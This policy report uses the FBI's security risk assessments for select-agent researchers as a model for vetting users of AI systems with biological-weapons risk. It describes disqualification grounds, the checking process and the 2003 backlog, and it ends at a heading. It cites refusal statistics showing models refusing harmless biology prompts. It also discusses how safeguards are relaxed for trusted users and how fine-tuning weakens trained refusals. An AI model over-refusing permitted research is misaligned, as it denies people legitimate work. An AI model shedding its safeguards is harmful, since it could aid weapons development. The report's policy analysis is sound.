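# FBI security risk assessments for pathogen researchers as a precedent for screening users of hazardous AI models

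## The security risk assessment and the question it raises for AI models

A security risk assessment is a search of government records by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) for facts that would disqualify a person from working with select agents. These are the pathogens and toxins that the United States government lists as a potentially severe threat to human, animal or plant health. The list includes the anthrax bacterium, Ebola virus, foot-and-mouth disease virus and ricin. Since 2003, the law has required this search before anyone in the country works with a select agent, with narrow exemptions such as the one for clinical laboratories that find a select agent while diagnosing a patient.

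Developers of AI models now have a similar problem. Their newest models can answer enough hard biology questions that the developers worry about their use in making weapons, so they train the models to refuse some requests and add filters that block others. These safeguards also affect researchers who study dangerous pathogens to protect against them. Giving those researchers a version that refuses less would require someone to decide who qualifies, and the US government has been making a comparable decision about laboratory staff for more than twenty years.

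### The anthrax letters and the two Acts

In September and October 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two United States senators. Five people died and 17 fell ill. The Department of Justice concluded years later, after Congress had legislated, that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist whose job involved working with anthrax.

A 1996 law required laboratories to register before they shipped or received select agents. It did not cover laboratories that only stored the agents, and it did not restrict which people could have access to them. The USA PATRIOT Act, which became law in October 2001, made it a crime for a "restricted person" to possess, ship or receive a select agent. Restricted persons included people with a serious criminal conviction and people unlawfully present in the country. But the Act had no procedure for finding out whether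 a given microbiologist was a restricted person, and a laboratory director could hardly search criminal and immigration records alone.

Congress created the procedure in June 2002, in the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act (the Bioterrorism Act). The law extended regulation from the transfer of select agents to their possession and use. Laboratories had to register to possess the agents and submit the names of staff who needed access, so that the Attorney General could check them against government databases. The FBI runs these checks for the Attorney General. Part of the statute, the Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act, set up parallel rules for animal and plant diseases.

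The result is unusual in American science, where most oversight of laboratory safety and security rests on guidance or grant conditions, and privately funded work generally escapes both. The Congressional Research Service pointed out in *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) that no overarching federal law in this field carries enforceable penalties beyond those of the select agent programme. The FBI's check, however, applies to a company that spends its own money on anthrax research as much as it does to a university.

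### Who does what

Two agencies jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) regulates agents that threaten people, and a branch of the Department of Agriculture, the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), regulates those that threaten livestock and crops. Both agencies regulate some agents, such as anthrax, and a laboratory that holds these may choose which agency to deal with.

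The laboratory first applies to register, listing the agents it wants, the rooms it will use, the work it plans, and the people who will have access. Inspectors visit, and if the laboratory meets the rules, it becomes a registered entity. One person, the responsible official, answers for its compliance. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments*, a set of instructions for laboratories, describes the next steps. The responsible official sends the CDC or APHIS the name of each person who needs access. The agency issues an identifying number for that person, who fills in a form and gives fingerprints. The responsible official reviews and signs the form, and the package goes to the Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group, an FBI unit in Clarksburg, West Virginia. The FBI looks for disqualifying facts and reports its findings to the agency, which grants or denies access.

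So a scientist cannot apply alone, because someone at a registered laboratory must first have said that this person needs the agent for work the laboratory has described to the government. The FBI only runs an electronic records check to determine whether the scientist is a restricted person. Others judge whether the research is worth doing and whether the scientist is competent to do it. An approval lasts three years, after which the scientist needs a new one.

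The programme is small. At the end of 2024 it covered 230 registered entities and 8,902 approved people, an average of about 39 people per entity, according to its annual report (Federal Select Agent Program, 2025). Universities and colleges made up 36 per cent of the entities, state and local government bodies 29 per cent, commercial firms 17 per cent and federal laboratories 13 per cent, with private non-profit bodies making up the rest. Some of the entities are public health laboratories that do diagnosis rather than research, so the 8,902 is not a count of American scientists who study select agents.

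The number of registered entities has fallen gradually since 2015, apart from small rises in 2022 and 2024, and 105 entities withdrew over the decade. About half of those registered in 2024, 119 of them, held at least one Tier 1 agent. Tier 1 agents carry the greatest risk of deliberate misuse, and people who work with them face further checks by their own institutions. Registering a new laboratory can be slow. One of the seven applications that the programme approved in 2024 dated from 2019. The laboratory may be as likely a cause of such a delay as the inspectors, and the delay is separate from the time the FBI takes to assess a person.

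### How developers rate their models

In this report, an AI model is hazardous if it could materially help someone make or use a weapon, and the concern is mainly with biological weapons. Developers judge whether their own models are hazardous and publish their conclusions in system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards at release.

OpenAI grades its models under its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it could give "meaningful assistance to novice actors with basic relevant training" who set out to create a biological or chemical threat. BGR, a technology news site, quoted this wording in June 2025, when OpenAI placed o3, one of its most advanced models, below that level. The next month OpenAI treated a product, ChatGPT agent, as High for the first time. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applied the level to all three models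 of a new family, including the cheapest. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, also rates both of its models, Astra and the lighter Sol, as High. The newsletter writer thezvi, who quotes this rating in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, doubted that the two models reach "Critical", the one level above High, in biology, but was not confident that they don't.

Anthropic reached its own threshold a little earlier. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than any earlier model because, in internal tests, the model had been better than its predecessors at advising novices on biological weapons, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. The company now uses two thresholds. Anthropic (2026) explains that a model meets CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known chemical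 or biological weapons. CB-2 concerns new weapons, which take rare expertise to develop. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, both from September 2026, as meeting CB-1 but not CB-2. It rates Claude Haiku 5.5, its small, fast model for high-volume work, the same way. At both companies, then, the lower rating no longer applies to only a few exceptional models.

These ratings are decisions about safeguards, and a developer may make one without proof that anybody could build a weapon with the model's help. The cards often say that the developer will "treat" a model as having a given rating. Anthropic ran only automated tests in this area for Haiku 5.5, reasoning that the model is not at the frontier. Outside testing gives some support to the developers' caution. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risk, tested GPT-6.2 Astra on difficult practical questions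 in virology before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the model's score as about 61 per cent, against 21.6 per cent for human experts. The margin is large, but the score leaves out questions the model refused, and answering questions about laboratory work is much easier than doing it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, reworded the company's upper threshold, CB-2. The threshold had covered a model that could "significantly help" people trying to develop novel weapons, and it now covers one that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic said in the same report that its models may give significant uplift to people trying to develop such weapons and still not meet the new threshold. A model below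 CB-2 may therefore still be useful to a trained biologist with bad intentions. This matters for any screening scheme, since trained biologists are the people who will apply.

### Why some researchers want fewer refusals

A vaccine designer may want to know which changes to a virus would let it escape the antibodies her vaccine produces, so that she can prepare for them. The same answer would help someone trying to defeat the vaccine. A filter that checks only the question cannot reliably distinguish the two people, so a cautious developer will block both.

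Anthropic acknowledges that the safeguards on Opus 5.5, its strongest model of the autumn, limit biology research capabilities that could do good as well as harm. These safeguards are broader than those on Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Some models block much more. SecureBio regularly runs BioTIER, its set of 542 biology prompts, on models from ten developers to see what they refuse. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that one Anthropic model answered only about 37 per cent of the harmless prompts in October and about 57 per cent in early November. BioTIER has three tiers of prompts. SecureBio thinks the most dangerous topics should stay restricted, ordinary biology should be open to everyone, and potentially risky subjects in between "should be accessible to verified researchers", which would require someone to verify them.

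OpenAI has shown how much difference refusal settings alone can make. On 30 October 2026 it released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development that it supplies only to organisations it approves. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that the model has the same weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as GPT-6 Astra, and that OpenAI added no training data and did no further tuning. On a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2 per cent of the questions and GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4 per cent. The share of correct answers rose from 63.3 to 78.3 per cent. Since the underlying model was no better at biology, the gain came from answering questions it had previously refused.

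Safety testers need fewer refusals for a different reason: refusals hide what a model can do. On the same test, GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3 per cent with refusals counted as failures to answer, which is below the 80 per cent that OpenAI takes as an indication of High capability. OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as correct, to allow for knowledge that safety training may conceal, and that score was 85.0 per cent. The true figure is presumably between the two, and the only way to find it is to test a version that answers.

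### Four forms of access

"Access to a model" can mean several things, and the risk a developer takes by trusting the wrong person depends heavily on which kind of access it grants.

In ordinary use, the kind most people have, a person sends questions to a model that runs on the developer's computers with every safeguard in place. Some safeguards are refusals that the developer has trained into the model. Others are classifiers, separate programs that read the traffic and block what looks dangerous.

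A developer can instead offer use with relaxed safeguards, where the model still runs on the developer's computers but some of the refusals or classifiers are off. For its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio received one variant with the biological classifiers disabled and another, which OpenAI has not released, with neither biological classifiers nor trained biological refusals. GPT-Rosalind-6 is a milder case, and OpenAI says that it still refuses to help make biological weapons. SecureBio argues that trained refusals remain an important layer of protection because a developer may switch off the classifiers for trusted users. In each case, the developer can record what people ask and end their access the same day.

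Fine-tuning goes further, because the user continues training the model on their own data, perhaps a laboratory's unpublished measurements, and so changes its weights. This may add a skill that the developer never tested. It may also weaken the model's trained refusals, whether or not the user intends it, because the refusals are in the weights too. In biology, the starting model does not have to be large. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes work by Stanford University and the Arc Institute in which models trained on genomes helped to design complete viruses that infect bacteria; 16 of the designs worked. If the fine-tuned model stays on the developer's machines, the developer can still monitor its use and shut it down.

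The developer loses that control once someone else has the weights. Anyone with a copy can run it on their own hardware, alter it and pass it on, and the developer cannot recall it if doubts about that person arise later. If the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, it cannot screen the people who get them. Screening can help only if the developer limits copies to chosen recipients, and the decision about each recipient has to be right the first time.

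Most of the argument about screening concerns access to models with relaxed safeguards, which developers grant at their own discretion. In September 2026 Anthropic said that it had blocked scientists who were using its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. This is the company's own account, but if it is accurate, developers need to check more than scientific credentials. The FBI checks for a short list of facts that Congress wrote into the criminal code, and credentials are not among them.

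## The law: who is disqualified and how the FBI checks

### Nine grounds that compel refusal

Section 175b of Title 18 of the U.S. Code lists nine grounds, any one of which makes someone a restricted person. A restricted person who knowingly possesses, ships or receives a select agent that threatens people faces up to ten years in prison. The crime does not cover agents that threaten only livestock or crops, such as foot-and-mouth disease virus, but the Federal Select Agent Program denies restricted persons access to those too.

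The statute is terse. The FBI (2023) explains most of its terms in the instructions to form FD-961, which every applicant fills in. Under the statute and these definitions, a restricted person is someone who:

- is under indictment, or a similar formal charge, for a crime that carries more than a year in prison;
- has a conviction for such a crime from an American or a foreign court (the maximum sentence counts, whatever the judge imposed, but a conviction stops counting after a pardon or expungement);
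- is a fugitive from justice, which includes someone who leaves a state to avoid giving evidence in a criminal case;
- uses a controlled substance unlawfully;
- is a foreigner in the United States unlawfully, for instance after overstaying a visa;
- has ever received a formal ruling of mental incapacity or dangerousness, or a formal commitment to a mental institution (a voluntary stay does not count);
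- is a foreigner without permanent residence whose country is on the State Department's list of state sponsors of terrorism, or, whatever their nationality, acts for the government of such a country;
- has a dishonourable discharge from the US armed forces;
- belongs to a terrorist organisation or acts for one.

Eight of these grounds date from the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. In December 2004 Congress added the ground on terrorist organisations and extended the one on state sponsors of terrorism to people of any nationality who act for such a government.

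Most grounds for disqualification are facts that a court, military tribunal or immigration office has already recorded, so an FBI office in West Virginia can check them without meeting the applicant. Drug use is the main exception, because most of it leaves no record.

The list closely resembles an older one in federal gun law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Federal Gun Ban Unconstitutional as Applied to Marijuana User* (2026), 18 U.S.C. 922(g) bars nine categories of people from possessing firearms. Six of them are also in the pathogen law: people with serious convictions, fugitives, unlawful drug users, people with a mental adjudication or commitment, foreigners in the country unlawfully, and people with a dishonourable discharge. Both laws also restrict people under indictment, but gun law does so in a separate provision that bars them only from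 acquiring guns, not from keeping those they already own.

Gun law also bars people who have renounced US citizenship, people under certain domestic violence restraining orders, people with misdemeanour convictions for domestic violence, and most foreigners on temporary visas. The pathogen law has none of these grounds, but it adds the ones on state sponsors of terrorism and terrorist organisations. A man barred from owning a gun because of a misdemeanour conviction for beating his wife could therefore qualify to work with plague bacteria or anthrax, as could a French doctoral student who generally could not buy a gun. The overlap between the two laws suggests that Congress mostly reused a general list of people it did not trust with dangerous things and added terrorism, rather than studying who misuses pathogens.

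### Suspicion, where the programme has a choice

The Bioterrorism Act of 2002 added three grounds for disqualification that require no charge or conviction. They apply when a federal law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects a person of committing a federal crime of terrorism, of knowing involvement with an organisation that engages in terrorism or intentional crimes of violence, or of being an agent of a foreign power. The foreign power need not be on the State Department's list of state sponsors of terrorism, so this last ground could also cover people who spy for other countries.

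The government's online text of the regulations, eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins* (2005), as amended to August 2026, provides that a restricted person's access approval "will be denied or revoked", while that of someone under suspicion "may be denied, limited, or revoked". The CDC or APHIS must therefore bar a microbiologist with a twenty-year-old felony conviction, but has discretion over one whom the FBI suspects of helping a violent group. Discretion makes sense for suspects because an intelligence report may be wrong, and a refusal may alert the suspect to an investigation.

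The distinction may have been less clear in the early years. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program* (2005) describes the suspicion grounds as requiring the FBI to designate an applicant as restricted.

The regulations also allow the CDC or APHIS to refuse, limit or revoke access when "necessary to protect public health and safety". This is the only open-ended ground, and the regulations do not define it. To use it, the agency would need to learn of a danger that the FBI's search is not designed to find.

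### One application, from form to decision

Suppose a registered university hires a virologist to work on Ebola virus, and the responsible official requests access for her. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*, her identifying number is hers to keep if she moves to another laboratory.

Applicants fill out the five-page Form FD-961. They list their aliases and nicknames, every state they have lived in since they were 18, their email addresses, their driver's licence number, and every citizenship they hold or have given up. Nine questions cover the nine statutory grounds for disqualification, and applicants answer each with yes, no or unsure. They must explain any yes or unsure in writing and attach supporting documents. The FBI does not process incomplete forms. Knowingly giving a false answer is a felony that carries up to five years in prison.

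She attaches a photograph and two fingerprint cards, which a local police department usually prepares for a fee. The responsible official then signs to confirm that the form is complete and that the applicant has answered the nine questions properly, so someone at her workplace sees her answers about drugs and psychiatric commitment before the FBI does.

The responsible official can ask the CDC or APHIS in writing to expedite the assessment for good cause. Examples in the regulations include public health or agricultural emergencies, national security and "a short term visit by a prominent researcher".

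At the FBI, an analyst in the Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group searches for her. A set of slides from July 2024, the FBI's *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024), lists the sources. (It also lists applicants' common mistakes, among them nicknames such as Tinkerbell, where the FBI wants names like Mike or Bob.)

Her fingerprints go through the FBI's national fingerprint system, a Defense Department system, the immigration and terrorism records of the Department of Homeland Security, and the files of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. Her name and personal details go through a wider set:

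- federal and state criminal records, outstanding warrants, the no-fly list and other terrorist information;
- immigration records;
- mental health records from the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Defense Department;
- a file on people whom gun law restricts;
- police incident reports, including complaints and traffic incidents;
- Accurint, a service that holds biographical and criminal information;
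- Canadian criminal and court records;
- classified FBI databases, which cover ongoing federal investigations.

Analysts also consult court websites and the legal database Westlaw. They presumably need Westlaw because an old conviction counts only if the law allowed more than a year in prison for the crime, and each state sets its own penalties.

The only foreign criminal records on the list are Canadian, although a conviction from any country counts. If the virologist arrived from Brazil last year, the FBI has to rely on what she discloses and whatever American agencies have on her. Domestic records have gaps too. In 2005 the Inspector General found that many state and local court records existed only on paper, so staff had to obtain copies. When an applicant disclosed a stay in a mental institution, staff had to find out whether it was voluntary, and some institutions were reluctant to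 tell them.

The analyst then determines whether she is a restricted person. The Inspector General observed that the criteria are specific and leave the FBI limited discretion.

If the CDC or APHIS then refuses her access, the virologist has 180 calendar days to appeal in writing, stating the facts on which she relies. She remains a restricted person while the appeal is pending. She can ask the FBI for a copy of her records to see what it found. An appeal can succeed if the FBI has confused her with someone else or treated a voluntary hospital stay as a commitment. Arguing that she has been harmless since committing a crime at 19 won't help, because the regulations require refusal even if that is true. She would do better to have the state expunge the conviction, which the Inspector General described as a route to a successful appeal. When the Inspector General reported, the burden of proof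 generally fell on the applicant, and the FBI set no limit on the number of appeals.

### What an approval allows

Approvals now last three years. In 2005 the limit was five years, and the FBI repeated the fingerprint check every three. To renew, the scientist sends a new form within the 90 days before expiry, normally without new fingerprint cards. The CDC or APHIS can cancel an approval early if new information emerges.

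The FBI learns of arrests between renewals through a service called Rap Back, which notifies the subscribing agency whenever police arrest someone whose fingerprints that agency has enrolled. An arrest does not disqualify anyone, but it may lead to an indictment, which does. Rap Back can also report warrants, court outcomes and entries on the sex offender registry, if the agency opts to receive them.

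The FBI enrols all foreign-born applicants in a further alert, so it learns when their details match a later entry in the Department of Homeland Security's biometric system. It therefore monitors naturalised citizens more than US-born citizens. Neither alert is designed to detect new drug use, a psychiatric commitment or a change of loyalties.

An approved scientist can work at a second laboratory without another assessment. The new laboratory obtains her identifying number and adds her to its registration. For a visit, she asks her own responsible official to have her approval status sent to the host for a set period. If her employer ends her access during that period, it must tell the host immediately. Someone whose access has ended altogether may need a new assessment, with new fingerprints.

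Many people enter these laboratories without approval. Under the regulations, a person has access if he possesses a select agent or is able to gain possession of it, so a cleaner alone beside an unlocked freezer of select agents has access even if he never opens it. The laboratory can seek approval for him, have an approved person escort him continuously, or add locks and alarms that keep him from the agents. If the responsible official agrees, a laboratory may even let a restricted person into the area, provided he is escorted and every agent is secured. In an emergency, firefighters may enter without an escort.

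### The Defense Department's 400 staff

In October 2003, a month before a compliance deadline, the Defense Department's Deputy Under Secretary for Counterintelligence and Security asked the FBI to exempt 400 employees who would not have their assessments in time. All of them held security clearances, and she argued that the investigations behind those clearances were similar enough to the FBI's check to make it redundant.

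The FBI, acting within an interagency working group, refused the exemption because of a legal determination that the Bioterrorism Act did not allow one, even for people with clearances. Because the decision rested on what the Act required, it left open whether the check added anything for these 400 people.

The Inspector General addressed that question by comparing the check with two fuller government investigations as they stood in 2005, one for access to Top Secret information and the other for "public trust" positions. These positions are sensitive government jobs that do not necessarily involve secrets. The table gives the main differences.

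| Source of information | Security risk assessment | Public trust investigation | Top Secret investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal records and fingerprints | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| FBI's classified indices | Yes | No | No |
| Foreign Terrorist Tracking Task Force | Yes | No | No |
| Immigration and student visa status | Yes | No | No |
| Veterans Affairs mental health records | Yes | No | No |
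| Credit report | No | Yes | Yes |
| Employment, education and residence checks | No | Yes | Yes |
| Interview with the applicant | No | Yes | Yes |
| Personal and professional references | No | Yes | Yes |
| Interview with the spouse | No | No | Yes |

The FBI's check was not redundant for Defense Department staff with security clearances, despite the department's claim, because the FBI searched several databases that clearance investigators did not routinely search. The department was right that these staff had already been through a more thorough investigation. The FBI looks for particular facts in government files, while a clearance investigator also asks people what the applicant is like. The Inspector General compared the sources used in the two investigations but not their results, so the table doesn't show which one finds more dangerous people, or whether the additional databases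 had ever exposed someone with a clearance.

Without the FBI's checks, many laboratories would probably not have screened their staff at all. The Inspector General reported that before the Bioterrorism Act, fewer than half of the country's laboratories ran background checks on staff with access to select agents. The share was about 80 per cent among research institutes and commercial facilities but under 20 per cent among state and university laboratories.

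### Five applicants

An Iranian doctoral student on a student visa is a restricted person because of his nationality, whatever his record or research, and neither the CDC nor APHIS can make an exception. The same applies to students from Cuba and North Korea, the only other countries left on the State Department's list of state sponsors of terrorism after it removed Syria, according to NOTUS's *U.S. Removes Syria From State Sponsor of Terrorism List*. Steptoe's *US Rescinds Syria's State Sponsor of Terrorism Designation* (2026) reports that the removal took effect on 24 August 2026 under two of the statutes that section 175b cites. Syrian students therefore became eligible that day if nothing else disqualified them. China and Russia are not on the list, so their nationals can qualify.

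If the Iranian student becomes a permanent resident, the nationality ground no longer applies to him. He could still be refused if he acted for the Iranian government, or if a federal agency suspected him on one of the other grounds. Immigration officials will have vetted him for residence, which gives some reason to treat him differently, but his training, relatives and opinions have not changed.

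The FBI tells applicants that using cannabis within the past year can disqualify them, even if their state allows it, because cannabis remains illegal under federal law. In April 2026 the federal government moved some cannabis to Schedule III, a less restrictive class of controlled substance. The order covers only approved medicines and marijuana under a state medical licence, and recreational marijuana stays in the strictest class, according to Taft's *DEA Reschedules FDA-Approved and State-Licensed Medical Marijuana to Schedule III* (2026). It is now less clear whether a patient with a state licence is disqualified, and the FBI's guidance to applicants, from 2023 and 2024, predates the change. The government also announced a hearing, to begin in June, on moving the rest of the drug to Schedule III, according to the Center for Medicinal Cannabis Research's *DOJ Places FDA-Approved and State-Licensed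 Medical Marijuana Products in Schedule III* (2026), but it would still be a controlled substance after that move.

Gun law has become more lenient towards drug users. Form FD-961 defines an unlawful user almost word for word as the firearms bureau, the ATF, did in 1997. That definition allows officials to infer current use from a single conviction or failed drug test in the past year. The ATF's *Revising Definition of "Unlawful User of or Addicted to Controlled Substance"* (2026) changed the firearms definition in January, after courts had held for years that one use was not enough to convict a gun owner. Dixon's *Case Summary* (2026) reports that in June the Supreme Court held the gun ban unconstitutional as applied to a regular marijuana user.

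Neither development directly changes the pathogen rule, because the ATF amended only firearms regulations and the Court relied on the Second Amendment right to bear arms. The ATF's reasoning might still help an applicant, since section 175b also uses the term "unlawful user" and courts have read it to require regular use. For now, the FBI says in its published answer that use within the past year is enough to disqualify an applicant.

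In practice, this rule depends on the applicant's honesty, because no database records whether someone smoked marijuana at a party. An applicant who admits to it loses access until at least a year has passed. Lying about it is a felony, but the FBI will probably never discover the lie.

A virologist in London who has accepted a post in Maryland meets none of the nine grounds for disqualification. But the FBI will not assess her until she is in the United States, and the programme requires foreign applicants to have a valid visa. If she sends the form early, the immigration search finds no record of legal entry, and the FBI designates her a restricted person for being in the country unlawfully, even though she is still in London. Once she arrives, her laboratory can ask for an expedited assessment. Waiting until she arrives is tolerable for laboratory work, since she has to travel to the pathogen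 anyway, but it would make less sense for an AI model that she could use from London.

The last applicant has a clean record and hates his employer. The laboratory has twice promoted younger colleagues over him, and he has begun to imagine an accident that would show how badly the director runs the place. The FBI will find nothing that disqualifies him. If a neighbour once called the police because he frightened her, an analyst might see the incident report but could not restrict him for anger, which is not a statutory ground. If somebody warned the CDC or APHIS, either agency could refuse him access to protect public health and safety. His colleagues may well have noticed something, but the FBI does not interview them. If he wants to work with a Tier 1 agent such as anthrax, his employer must also assess his reliability. For ricin, which is not a Tier 1 agent, the regulations require no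 inquiry into his trustworthiness beyond the FBI's records check.

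## An official audit: how long the checks take

The fullest official account of the FBI's speed is a March 2005 inspection report by the Office of the Inspector General, the internal watchdog of the Department of Justice, which includes the FBI. The office began the inspection in September 2004 because its counterpart at the Department of Health and Human Services was worried about the number of applications waiting in Clarksburg. The inspectors examined whether the FBI had a backlog and, if so, why, and looked for other weaknesses in the programme.

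According to the FBI's slide set *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group* (2009), the initial backlog ended on 31 May 2004, nearly four months before the inspection began. The inspectors therefore spent much of their effort reconstructing what had gone wrong in 2003.

The auditors interviewed the unit's managers and the staff who ran the checks, talked to officials at the CDC and APHIS, read the file of every appeal, and analysed the unit's monthly productivity reports. They did not examine whether restricted persons were being kept away from select agents, since that was a job for the two departments that grant access. They listed no applicants or laboratories among the people they spoke to, and their figures on the queue all come from the FBI unit's internal statistics. The audit is therefore informative about how long files stayed in Clarksburg, but it contains almost nothing about how the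 wait affected laboratories.

### The queue of 2003

The government left itself little time to set up the checks. The CDC and APHIS issued their rules in December 2002, and the Attorney General made the FBI responsible for the checks at the end of January 2003. On 25 March the FBI's director chose the division that would carry them out, and applications were due on 11 April. Everyone who needed access had to have approval by 12 November.

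Laboratories mostly missed the April date. The FBI received 9,720 applications by the November deadline, but only 1,108 of them, or 11 per cent, had arrived by 11 April. Another 861 came in the first 12 days of November. When they arrived, 3,948 applications (41 per cent) were unusable because they lacked the form or the fingerprint cards, had gaps in the answers, or came with illegible prints. The FBI could not begin on these until the missing pieces came, which sometimes took months. It sent responsible officials more than 2,450 letters about them, according to the CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2003), a rule issued that November.

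The Inspector General published the number of applications received and the number pending for each month. The difference is the number the FBI had finished, including those that applicants or laboratories had withdrawn.

| Date in 2003 | Received so far | Pending | Finished so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of May | 2,709 | 2,706 | 3 |
| End of June | 4,994 | 4,402 | 592 |
| End of July | 6,784 | 5,625 | 1,159 |
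| End of August | 7,487 | 5,806 | 1,681 |
| End of September | 8,132 | 5,276 | 2,856 |
| End of October | 8,859 | 3,657 | 5,202 |
| 12 November | 9,720 | 3,855 | 5,865 |

The FBI finished almost no cases in its first seven weeks. The missing paperwork must be part of the reason, and another is probably that the unit was less than two months old. But in October it finished about 2,350 cases, roughly twice the 1,200 a month that the Inspector General gives as its capacity at the time. The CDC mentioned that the FBI had taken staff from other important programmes to finish as many as it could.

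On 31 October, 12 days before the deadline, the FBI replaced the unit's 18 people, who were on loan from the system that checks gun buyers, with a permanent staff of nine. Seven did the checks and two were managers. The new staff needed training, and monthly capacity fell from about 1,200 to 500.

At the deadline, 3,855 applications were pending. The Inspector General's conclusion gives this as the peak, but the audit's chart shows a peak of about 5,800 in August. Only 628 of the 3,855 counted as a backlog, which the FBI defined as cases still open more than 45 days after it received a complete application. That number may be too high, because the database did not yet separate out incomplete files, so some of the 628 may have been waiting for the applicant.

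The CDC and APHIS also created a new database entry whenever someone reapplied after changing jobs or names. By March 2004 the FBI had found more than 1,300 duplicates, which may have made the queue look longer than it was.

### Provisional access

Under the original rules, anyone without an approval on 12 November would have had to stop work, so the Defense Department asked for an exemption for 400 of its staff. The FBI told the CDC and APHIS that it could not finish the checks in time even if every missing document arrived immediately, and on 3 November the two agencies amended the rules.

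The amendment allowed the CDC to grant a person provisional access if the FBI had the complete form and fingerprint cards by 12 November and a laboratory had identified a legitimate need. This access had no expiry date and lasted until the agency made its final decision. Laboratories could get provisional registration on similar terms, but one that had not lawfully held select agents in February 2003 also needed a finding that public health or national security warranted the exception. The CDC put the change into effect without first holding the usual public comment period, to avoid disrupting "hundreds of entities and thousands of individuals". CIDRAP News' *USDA will issue temporary permits to handle 'select agents'* (2003) reported that APHIS gave a similar reason for its own version, citing diagnostic work as well as research and teaching.

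The deadline still applied to the 908 people who had not submitted everything, and they could not work with select agents until they were approved. The other 2,947 had complete files and could receive provisional access if they met the remaining rules. The Inspector General did not report how many of them received it, or whether the FBI later found that any were restricted persons.

The risk this added is hard to judge. Many of these people had worked with the same pathogens for years without any federal check, so a few more months made little difference to the danger they posed. But the provision also covered newcomers, who could start work on Ebola virus before the FBI began checking them.

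The FBI predicted that, at 500 cases a month, it would clear the queue by June 2004, and it did. Pending applications fell to 2,652 at the end of December, 1,566 at the end of March and 401 in June. A scientist whose case was among the last could have worked under a provisional grant of access for more than six months.

### Why some cases take months

FBI officials told the inspectors that collecting the information for one application could take from two weeks to six months. The quickest applications presumably came from people with clean records and complete forms. Checks involving old arrests or disclosed psychiatric stays took longer, and getting copies of court papers alone could add several months.

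The FBI also sent foreign applicants' details to the immigration authorities to check their visa and work status. Every applicant's details went to the Foreign Terrorist Tracking Task Force, a separate part of the FBI. Sometimes these bodies could not run the search on the details they received, so the FBI had to ask the applicant for a birth certificate or an alien registration number. Such complications could add weeks or months.

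The longest waits therefore fell on foreigners and on people with something in their past to explain, including many who turned out to be eligible. Hiring more analysts would shorten the wait for everyone else, but it would not help county courts find old records faster.

Some of this has probably become faster. Since August 2004, applicants have sent their forms straight to the FBI instead of through the CDC or APHIS, which the FBI said reduced delays. The FBI also said that by July 2024 its analysts could look up immigration records through the same system they use for arrest warrants and could consult court websites. Fingerprints were still a problem because the unit did not yet accept them electronically.

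### What 45 days means

The Inspector General used the 45-day figure somewhat inconsistently. A footnote gives it as the average time to complete an application, calculated over three months. Elsewhere it is the unit's target, and the summary describes the FBI as "routinely processing the applications in 45 days or less", which makes it close to a maximum. If 45 days was the average and some cases took six months, many must have taken longer than 45 days, but if nearly all cases were finished within 45 days, the average was lower.

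The size of the queue offers a way to check. Little's law, a standard result in queueing theory, applies to any queue that is neither growing nor shrinking much:

average wait = average number waiting ÷ number arriving per month

Total applications rose from 10,044 at the end of 2003 to 13,287 at the end of 2004, or about 270 new applications a month. From June to December 2004, the number pending was steady and averaged 339. Dividing 339 by 270 gives an average wait of 1.26 months, or about 38 days. Around 40 of the pending files were incomplete, and without them the wait comes to about 34 days. So the average was probably somewhat below the footnote's 45 days, which was either rounded up or taken from an earlier, slower period.

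Later figures support the same conclusion. The FBI stated in 2009 that, since clearing the backlog, it had completed over 95 per cent of assessments within 45 days. By April of that year it had received 30,696 applications and finished all but 323. Applications had arrived at about 340 a month since the end of 2004, and dividing the 323 unfinished ones by that rate, as before, gives an average wait of about 29 days.

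An applicant would have waited longer than this. The FBI's 45 days begin when it has a complete application and end when it reaches its own finding, after which the CDC or APHIS still has to decide. The applicant must also get fingerprints taken and fill in the form, which takes an hour and a half by the government's estimate in the Federal Register. An application with a mistake may go back and forth before the 45 days begin. The FBI's 2014 instructions also ruled out forms signed more than 90 days earlier, and turning away old and incomplete forms helps keep the official queue short.

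The 2009 figure appears to be the latest official processing time. Neither the FBI's 2024 overview of the check nor the Federal Select Agent Program's answers to common questions gives one. The omission is a little odd, because the programme publishes a target for sending laboratories their inspection reports. It aims to do so within 30 business days, and did for 88 per cent of the 164 reports it issued in 2025.

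The FBI's workload has not grown since 2004. In fiscal year 2023 it counted 3,007 people who completed the form, or about 250 a month, slightly fewer than in 2004. About 65 per cent of applications were renewals. People who renew early enough still have a valid approval while the FBI checks them, so delays mostly affect the other 35 per cent, around 1,050 people a year. The programme reminds responsible officials four times that an approval is due to expire, the last time 45 days before the date. It may still consider 45 days enough for most cases, but this is a guess based on the reminder schedule.

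### Twenty thousand applicants at once

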